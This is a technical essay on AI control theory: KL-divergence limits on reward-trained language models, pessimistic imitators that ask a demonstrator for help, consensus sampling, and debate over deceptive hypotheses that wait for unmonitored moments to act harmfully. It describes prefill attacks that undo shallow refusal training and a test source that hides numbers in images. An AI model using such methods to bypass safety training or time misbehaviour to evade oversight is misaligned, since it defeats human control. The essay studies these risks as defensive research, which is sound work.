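Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten released models before and after training on rewards or preferences. Between 68.5 and 96.0 percent of each model's weights stayed the same. The model with 96.0 percent had learned from existing responses. Among the four that learned from their own outputs, the highest figure was 86.0 percent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model. The researchers also repeated a training run but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. The resulting model scored 72.2 percent on a set of MATH problems, compared with 69.8 percent for the model from the first run.

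An update to a small share of the weights can still have a very long description. In one model with 7 billion weights, 23 percent of them changed, or 1.6 billion. A simple code needs about 0.78 bits per weight in the model just to record which ones changed, or 5.4 billion bits in all. Some of the positions are predictable, since two runs with different random seeds had 60 percent of their changed weights in common, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. Even so, these figures give no reason to think the update could be described in a few hundred or a few thousand bits.

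The sparsity may also be a result of rounding. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that it disappeared in the paper's own experiments when weights were stored with 32 bits instead of 16, although the models performed identically. Reward training takes many steps as small as 0.001, and in the 16-bit format a step that small leaves a weight just above 1 unchanged, because neighbouring values there are 0.0078 apart.

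Both groups found that the updates have full or nearly full rank. This is consistent with the success of rank-1 updates, because unrestricted training need not find the update with the shortest description, even if a much shorter one would score as well. Premise 3 concerns the shortest update that scores as well.

### From 208 bits to a KL divergence

The mixture inequality does not limit the trained model's distance from the base model, because the base model is just one of the 2^208 models that the thirteen numbers can produce, the one in which all thirteen are zero. If the base model's predictions were instead an equally weighted average over all 2^208 models, the inequality would put each of them, including the trained model, within 144 nats of the base model (208 bits multiplied by 0.693).

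An update with a short description can therefore cause a very large divergence. Reversing the sign of all the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens takes one bit to describe, and it makes the least likely tokens the most likely. If those tokens had probabilities of about one in a billion, each would add 20.7 nats to the divergence. Moderate divergences also add up over many answers. If a trained model diverges by 0.3 nats per answer and each problem starts a new conversation, the total passes 144 nats at the 481st answer.

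Shenfeld and colleagues provide some evidence that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to divergence. In a small image-recognition task, they tried to predict how much of an earlier task a network would forget. KL divergence from the original network explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change explained between 34 and 58 percent. If weight change determined divergence, it should have predicted forgetting about as well as divergence did.

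Morris and colleagues report a negligible KL divergence between two copies of the same trained model, one that writes answers and one that learns from them. This divergence does not measure how far the trained model is from the base model.

The 208 bits describe the trained model only to someone who already has the base model's 122 billion bits of weights, so they are not a short program for the trained model. But the proof of Theorem 1 likewise depends on the extra length of each twin beyond its original, so measuring the update relative to the base model is not unreasonable. The proof also needs the predictor to contain altered versions of its own hypotheses, weighted according to their extra length. A network might behave as if it contained them by learning from the text in its context. Researchers could check this, much as in the refund test proposed earlier, by showing the base model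 a long series of the trained model's solutions and seeing whether the total log-ratio levels off below 144 nats (208 bits).

### The distance that reward training covers

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. On the science questions, reward training matched the accuracy of supervised training while diverging much less from the base model. To find out why, they compared four methods. The two that learned from the model's own outputs stayed closer to the base model than the two that learned from fixed data, whether or not a method also used wrong answers as negative examples.

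Their explanation starts from the fact that, of all the policies that always succeed, the closest to the base policy is the base policy conditioned on success. Its KL divergence from the base policy is log(1/p), where p is now the base model's success rate. They prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest successful policy the model can represent, provided the set of representable policies meets certain conditions. Neural networks do not generally meet these conditions, and in the image task reward training did not reach the minimum divergence. Supervised training on labels from the closest successful distribution caused even less forgetting than reward training did.

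The image task also shows that closeness and simplicity can favour different solutions. The network is given a handwritten digit and succeeds if it names any digit of the same parity, so 4 is a correct answer for an image of an 8. Suppose the original network gives each of the five correct answers a probability of 0.18. Conditioning on success raises each probability to 0.2, with a divergence of 0.11 nats. Always answering 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones is simpler to state, but its divergence is 1.71 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues used this rule as one of their supervised labellings. At similar accuracy, reward training produced much smaller divergences than supervised training.

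These results make it less likely that training will find the policy described in the proof of Theorem 1. Reward training strengthens what the model already does some of the time, so it tends towards nearby policies, whether or not they are simple. Thinking Machines point out that a model that never earns any reward learns nothing from it. But when a nearby policy does earn high reward, a KL limit hardly restrains training. The tasks here reward correct answers, so such a policy is also a good one. With a flawed reward, the same tendency would strengthen any exploits the base model already uses occasionally.

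Shenfeld and colleagues mainly use KL(β‖π), which averages over the base model's outputs, because it predicts forgetting slightly better than KL(π‖β). But a KL limit caps KL(π‖β), which is also the quantity in their theorem. The two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well in the image task, but they can differ greatly in other cases.

### Where in a response the divergence falls

The silent teacher added most of its divergence in the first few replies. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can similarly add most of its divergence in the first few tokens of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that such training often changes little beyond the probabilities of those tokens. Suppose a base model starts its reply to a certain request with a refusal once in 1,000 times, and keeps refusing when it does. A policy that always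 refuses adds 6.9 nats in the opening words and almost nothing afterwards.

This pattern makes the training easy to undo. An attacker who can write the first few words of a compliant answer skips the part where the model differs from the base model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes such attacks and trains a model to assess each request and write an explicit decision before it answers. The divergence between that model and an unaligned version is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision, and then fades, so this is also a switch, but a later and more gradual one.

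Other training changes the whole response. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes safety training for reasoning models with rewards that a program can verify. The trained model's divergence from its base model stays high throughout the reasoning and the final answer on safety prompts, but is very low on general prompts. A low average on general prompts is therefore weak evidence about the total divergence on prompts where behaviour has changed.

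*SAVeR²* averages the divergence at each position over the texts in a dataset. These averages sum to the total KL(π‖β) only if the trained model generated the texts and they all have the same length. If the texts come from another source, the averages measure how much the two models' predictions differ on those texts.

If reward training switches a policy to behaviour that the base model readily continues, we would expect the two to diverge only briefly. But such behaviour can still require a long program, as a polite refusal in English does.

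### A test of premise 3

A direct test needs a task for which researchers can calculate the highest possible reward. A simulated complaints desk would work, with 20 complaints per episode, a few possible actions for each and known rules for how customers respond. The researchers would train a base network on the records of an artificial demonstrator, as in the test proposed for premise 4.

They would then set targets at, say, 50, 90, 99 and 99.9 percent of the distance from the base network's reward to the maximum. For each target, they would look for the smallest update that reaches it by training one number, then two, then four, and storing each with as few bits as possible. They would also have to count the choice of random seed, because choosing the best of 1,000 runs adds about 10 bits to the update's description. For each successful policy, they would sample whole episodes and add up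 log(π/β) over the actions.

Premise 3 predicts that the description length levels off as the target approaches the maximum. If 300 bits are enough for 99 percent, 99.9 percent should need only slightly more, since the search program differs between the two targets only in a stored number. If 99.9 percent needs 3,000 bits, the last part of the reward probably depends on many separate exceptions that the network has no short way to describe. The results of Morris and colleagues look more like the second case, but they stop far below the maximum.

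As a control, a second reward could split 2,000 customers at random into two groups of 1,000, adding a bonus for refunding each customer in the first group and subtracting one for refunding each customer in the second. Describing this reward takes about 2,000 bits, and a policy close to the maximum has to store most of them. If the method also gave 300 bits for this task at 99.9 percent, it would be undercounting.

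The sampled divergences would show whether policies with short descriptions are close to the base network. Suppose the description length levels off at 300 bits (208 nats). If the divergence also stays below 208 nats when episodes become ten times longer, the network is behaving like a Bayes mixture for these policies. If the divergence keeps growing with episode length, premise 3 may be true for this task while premise 4 fails for this network.

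The smallest update the researchers find is only an upper limit on the description length, because a shorter description may exist that training cannot reach. The size of that update also depends on the base network. In a small simulated world, the researchers could therefore write the near-optimal policy as an ordinary search program and measure its length separately. The base network's probability for that program's actions would then show how close a policy with a known short program is to the base network, whether or not reward training would find that policy.

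Researchers could use the same setup to compare a narrow change with a broad one. Suppose the training reward covers only complaints about late deliveries and is highest for a refund. A policy that refunds only late deliveries and one that refunds everything earn the same training reward, but the broad policy has the shorter description because it does not need a test for lateness. If the base network refunds 1 percent of complaints and does not adapt, each policy adds 4.61 nats of KL divergence per late delivery, and the broad policy adds the same amount for every other complaint. Over 100 complaints, 10 of them about late deliveries, the totals are 46 nats for the narrow policy and 461 for the broad one. A KL penalty measured only on late deliveries could not distinguish the two policies. Researchers could check which one training produces under that penalty, and whether measuring the penalty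 on all complaints changes the result.

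## A predictive model that asks for help when it is uncertain

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the base policy with the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its credible hypotheses about the demonstrator assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

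### The lowest probability among credible hypotheses

The imitator chooses each action in four steps:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight.
2. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it.
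4. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to pick the action.

Suppose the complaints program can write a reply, pay a refund or edit the customer's rating. Three hypotheses have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. With α = 0.05, the second hypothesis stays because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99. The third drops out because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1.

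| | Reply | Refund | Edit rating | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis (0.90) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | |
| Second hypothesis (0.09) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | |
| Third hypothesis (0.01) | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Bayes mixture | 0.918 | 0.037 | 0.045 | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.58 |

A policy that always edits the rating is ln(1/0.045), or 3.1 nats, from the Bayes mixture. It is infinitely far from the pessimistic imitator, because the first hypothesis assigns that action zero probability. A smaller α makes the imitator ask for help more often. At α = 0.01, it would also keep the third hypothesis and ask for help 98 percent of the time.

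Requests also provide new data. If the demonstrator answers this request by writing a reply, the weight of the second hypothesis falls to 0.039, below the threshold. Only the first hypothesis then remains, and the imitator stops asking.

### A limit at least as strict as one on the demonstrator

Theorem 4 of Cohen and colleagues applies whenever the true demonstrator τ is among the kept hypotheses. The lowest probability on a list cannot exceed any other entry, so the pessimistic imitator ν gives every action at most the probability that τ gives it. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so for every sequence of actions

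log( π(a)/ν(a) ) ≥ log( π(a)/τ(a) ).

Averaging over the actions that π takes gives KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖τ), so every policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. This is the condition c = 0 from the earlier identity. If the demonstrator never edits ratings, no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator ever edits them either.

The theorem gives the designers the same protection they would get from using the demonstrator as the base policy, including the loose upper bounds on the probability of rare events.

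The new limit can also be too strict to allow any action. In the example, taking the lower of the two kept hypotheses' probabilities for each action gives a total of only 0.42, so a policy that never asks for help adds at least ln(1/0.42), or 0.87 nats, of KL divergence at each such step. It would use up a budget of 20 nats after 23 of these steps. If no action has positive probability under every kept hypothesis, any policy that acts has infinite KL divergence from the model.

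Cohen and colleagues let the agent decline to act. Ideally, a person would then choose the action. They suggest giving interrupted histories a utility of zero, which encourages the agent to act whenever its KL budget allows.

### How small α has to be

The guarantee depends on keeping the true demonstrator on the list. By Theorem 3, if α is less than δ times the demonstrator's prior weight w, the demonstrator stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

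The demonstrator has at most an α/w chance of ever dropping out, where w is its prior weight and α is the posterior weight below which it can drop out. To see why, let r be the mixture's probability for the demonstrator's record divided by the true probability. This ratio starts at 1, and while the demonstrator supplies the actions, its expected next value is never higher than its current value. The chance that r ever reaches N is therefore at most 1/N, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in N chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by N. The demonstrator's posterior weight is w/r, so it falls below α only if r exceeds w/α, which has probability at most α/w.

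Suppose the second hypothesis in the example is true. With α = 0.05, the chance of removing it is at most 0.05/0.09, or 56 percent, and a single reply is enough to remove it. With α just below 0.0009, the chance is at most 1 percent. Removing the hypothesis would then take six replies in a row, and a demonstrator who replies 40 percent of the time begins with six replies with probability 0.4 percent.

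This argument requires the weights to change only when the demonstrator acts, as they do in the 2022 paper. The mixture in Theorem 1 also learns from the agent's own actions, and the later paper uses the same posterior weights to define which hypotheses are kept. If the imitator learned from an agent's unusual actions as though they were the demonstrator's, the true hypothesis could lose so much weight that it was no longer kept. A designer who wants the guarantee therefore has to record whether the demonstrator or the agent chose each action.

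If the demonstrator's program is long, α has to be extremely small. A program of 1,000 bits has a prior weight of about 10^−301, so for δ = 0.01, α has to be about 10^−303. With α this small, the imitator keeps almost every hypothesis that fits the record, including the twins from the proof of Theorem 1. If the true program has half the posterior weight, the imitator keeps every twin that is up to about 1,005 bits longer.

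Some of those twins switch at the current step. Near the millionth step, encoding the step number takes about 29 bits, which leaves over 900 bits for the code that makes the switch. One kept twin replies from that step on, and another refunds. Each gives the other's action a probability of zero, so every action's minimum probability is zero and the imitator is certain to ask for help. The same happens at every step of any realistic lifetime. With a prior over all programs and an α based on this demonstrator's prior weight, the imitator would be safe but would never act alone.

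Cohen and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which the demonstrator acts alone for an initial period and the designers then use the posterior weights as the new prior. If the true program has a weight of one half at that point, an α just under 0.005 gives δ = 0.01. A twin with ten extra bits has a weight of about 0.0005, which is below α, so it drops out. The imitator can then act alone on steps where the remaining hypotheses agree.

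The twins cannot help a reward-trained agent, because either the imitator keeps them and asks for help when they disagree, or it drops them and they contribute no probability. But the designers must estimate the weight of the true hypothesis without knowing which one it is. If the demonstrator would change behaviour after some new event, the matching hypothesis might be one of the twins that the larger α removes. Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for choosing α, and they acknowledge that in practice the list may contain no exact model of the demonstrator.

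### How often the imitator asks for help

Let h be the probability of a request at a given step. The 2022 paper proves that the expected sum of h³ over all future steps is at most

A · (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of available actions. Because the sum is finite, h has to fall towards zero, although the total number of requests can still be infinite. For example, if h is 1/√t at step t, the cubes add up to only 2.6, but the imitator makes about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

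With the 1,000-bit demonstrator and δ = 0.01, the constant exceeds 10^1,211 for each available action. Since α must be smaller than w, the bound grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and do not know whether a better bound is possible.

They also tested the imitator on a small simulated task in which it made far fewer requests. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. For each client, she decides on four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and says yes to each with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3^12, or 531,441, hypotheses about her. A client leaves if the recommendations become at least 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the right one.

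With α = 10^−14, the imitator asked for help 487 ± 53 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. A client needs a recommendation in about three steps out of eight, so the imitator asked for help with about 4 percent of recommendations. At step 1,000 of one run, the kept hypotheses assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to one combination of features, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

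If all the hypotheses started with equal weight, the theorem's bound for this task is about 2 × 10^50, so the imitator did far better than guaranteed. But the task was also easy. The same three clients return throughout, and no hypothesis allows the demonstrator to change her behaviour, so the difficulty with twins that switch at a new event cannot arise.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, introduced the imitator to other researchers, and one dispute in the comments concerned how many requests for help it would make. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a case with N hypotheses and N decisions. On one decision, every false hypothesis recommends the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis disagrees with the rest. The imitator cannot identify the dangerous decision in advance,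 so it has to request help on all N, and the number of requests grows in proportion to 1/w.

Cohen replied that this case is unrealistic. He expects a large share of the false hypotheses to fail on any given observation, so each answer removes many of them and the number of requests grows only with log(1/w). He also argued that hypotheses that wait for a good moment to do harm would tend to choose the same moments, so one request could expose many of them. Christiano answered that a capable hypothesis of this kind would avoid any moment when disagreement was likely to trigger a request.

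Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a different rule in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. It applies when there are two possible actions and each hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. The designers assume that the harmful hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most e and that the true one has a prior weight of at least w. For each action, the imitator adds up the prior weights of the hypotheses that predict it and have not been ruled out. It takes the action with the larger total if the totals differ by more than e or if no remaining hypothesis predicts the other action. Otherwise, it asks for help.

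At first, the two sides are nearly equal whenever the imitator asks, so each answer removes about half of the remaining weight. After about log(1/e) requests, the remaining weight is close to e, and each further answer removes at least one hypothesis of weight w or more. The total is roughly log(1/e) + e/w requests. If e is 0.001 and w is 0.0001, that is about 20 requests, compared with 10,000 in Christiano's case.

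Christiano accepted this for deterministic demonstrators but thought there was a significant chance that e/w is 2^100 or more. Cohen expected the true hypothesis to have the shorter program, because a harmful one has to work out what the demonstrator would do and when to act differently. Christiano objected that a program can be shorter than its own subroutine, since a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. The twins in Theorem 1 are all longer than their originals, which fits Cohen's view, but nobody has measured the ratio for any realistic list of hypotheses.

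Christiano also asked whether waiting for help is safe. If many copies of an imitator encounter the same new event, they may all stop at the same time, and no demonstrator could answer them all in time.

### Ensembles and consensus sampling

Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation to the pessimistic imitator for a language model. Even the exact version with a restricted list must run many hypotheses at every step, while ordinary training produces a single network. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, might stand in for the kept hypotheses. They are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses.

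Five networks trained on the same text could easily share an error. If each gives a forbidden action a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, their minimum is also at least 1 in 10,000, and a policy can take the action with certainty at a KL divergence of at most 9.2 nats. Networks of this kind also give every token some positive probability, so their minimum stays above zero even where a demonstrator's probability is zero. If all five copy earlier text as readily as Mixtral seems to, a policy could still act as the silent teacher while staying close to their minimum in KL divergence.

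Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a practical method for combining models. It requires only the ability to sample from each of k models and to compute the probability that each gives to any output. The designers assume that at least s of the models are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and accepts that output with probability

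(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If it rejects the output, it draws another, and after R rejections it gives no answer. An output that is likely under only one model is therefore unlikely to be accepted.

With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm returns each output with exactly the lowest probability that any model assigns it, and otherwise declines. This is the pessimistic imitator's rule applied to whole outputs, with models in place of hypotheses. In the complaints example, with two models that match the kept hypotheses, the algorithm would answer 42 percent of the time. Using five rounds instead of one would reduce the chance of no answer from 58 to 6.6 percent.

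Kalai and colleagues prove that the consensus sampler's probability of producing an output in any set of unsafe outputs is at most R times the set's average probability under the safest s models. The same inequality holds for each single output, so the identity used earlier implies that a policy within b nats of the consensus sampler is within b + ln R nats of the average of the safe models. For R = 4, ln R is 1.39 nats.

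More rounds mean fewer refusals but a weaker guarantee. Suppose two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2. Overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of the two models' probabilities for that output. The chance of no answer after R rounds is then at most 0.9^R. With 44 rounds, this bound falls below 1 percent, but the risk can be up to 44 times the safe models' average.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on pictures with hidden messages. They used the image model Janus-Pro-7B as two ordinary sources and added a third that hid a 20-digit number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one. It gave no answer for 37 percent of the prompts when allowed one round, but answered every prompt when allowed four.

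The experiment did not test the main difficulty, low overlap between sources, because both ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped perfectly. Kalai and colleagues warn that separately trained language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the output. The pessimistic imitator has a similar problem with long texts. If its hypotheses left a 1 percent probability of asking for help at each token, it would finish only 7.6 percent of 256-token replies without asking.

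A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), proposes a version that records acceptance probabilities after failed draws and identifies models that are unsafe for a particular task.

Consensus sampling does not remove the problem in Theorem 1. If every model were a Bayes mixture with a simplicity prior, each would give a simple policy at least a small probability after a new event, so the lowest of these probabilities would still be positive. Kalai and colleagues say that their method fails if all the models produce unsafe outputs. The pessimistic imitator avoids the problem by taking the minimum over the hypotheses inside a mixture, where a single credible hypothesis can reduce an action's probability to zero.

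### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

An agent can also decide when to ask by measuring how much a situation resembles earlier ones, without comparing hypotheses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. It first proves that, without further restrictions on the mentor's policy, any agent whose rate of requests falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own right action. An agent that rarely asks never learns the right action for most regions and has to guess.

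The positive result has two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that standard methods can learn. The second is that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with a loss of safety at most proportional to the distance between them. The agent follows a policy that has agreed well with the mentor so far. It asks for help occasionally at random, and whenever no similar situation on record supports the action it is about to take. Over time, its overall chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and its rate of requests approaches zero.

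The second assumption excludes many of the switches that cause trouble for a Bayesian imitator. If step 1,048,576 looks almost the same as the step before, the mentor's earlier action must still be nearly safe, so the agent does not have to consider a sudden change. The designers have to justify this assumption for their own measure of distance, because an email that differs by one digit in an account number may require a completely different action.

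The rate of requests also falls very slowly when situations have many dimensions. For n dimensions and T steps, the upper bound on the number of requests grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million steps is 100,000 requests with one dimension and about 720,000 with ten. For text represented by thousands of numbers, the bound would be far too loose to be useful.

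*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to agents that must also earn reward where some mistakes are permanent. The agent's average reward per step is guaranteed to approach the mentor's, and its rate of requests for help again falls to zero. This guarantee does not cover an agent that maximises a flawed reward within a KL limit.

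### Useful acts that no person would take

One reader objected that the proposal by Cohen and colleagues works only until someone wants an AI to do something people cannot do. Cohen and colleagues partly agree. They describe their scheme as a route to safe and "decently superhuman" performance, but say that any KL limit meant to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could hold back a more capable system.

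A KL budget allows an agent to outperform its demonstrators by reliably repeating their rare successes. If a mathematician would find a certain proof once in 5,000 attempts, a policy can find it every time with a divergence of 8.5 nats. If a task has 40 decisions and people choose the best option 30 percent of the time at each, always choosing it adds 48 nats of divergence, though almost no person would complete the whole task that well. Plaut and colleagues describe a similar 2019 result by Kosoy, in which an agent with a finite list of hypotheses approaches the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

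The pessimistic imitator forbids any action that the demonstrators would never take, however useful it is. It also forbids some actions that they would take, because a single mistaken hypothesis among those it keeps is enough to rule an action out. Asking for help solves only the second problem, because the demonstrator responds by choosing an action, without judging the one that the agent would have preferred. If the agent has found an unfamiliar but sound way to treat malaria and asks for help, the demonstrator does whatever they would have done anyway.
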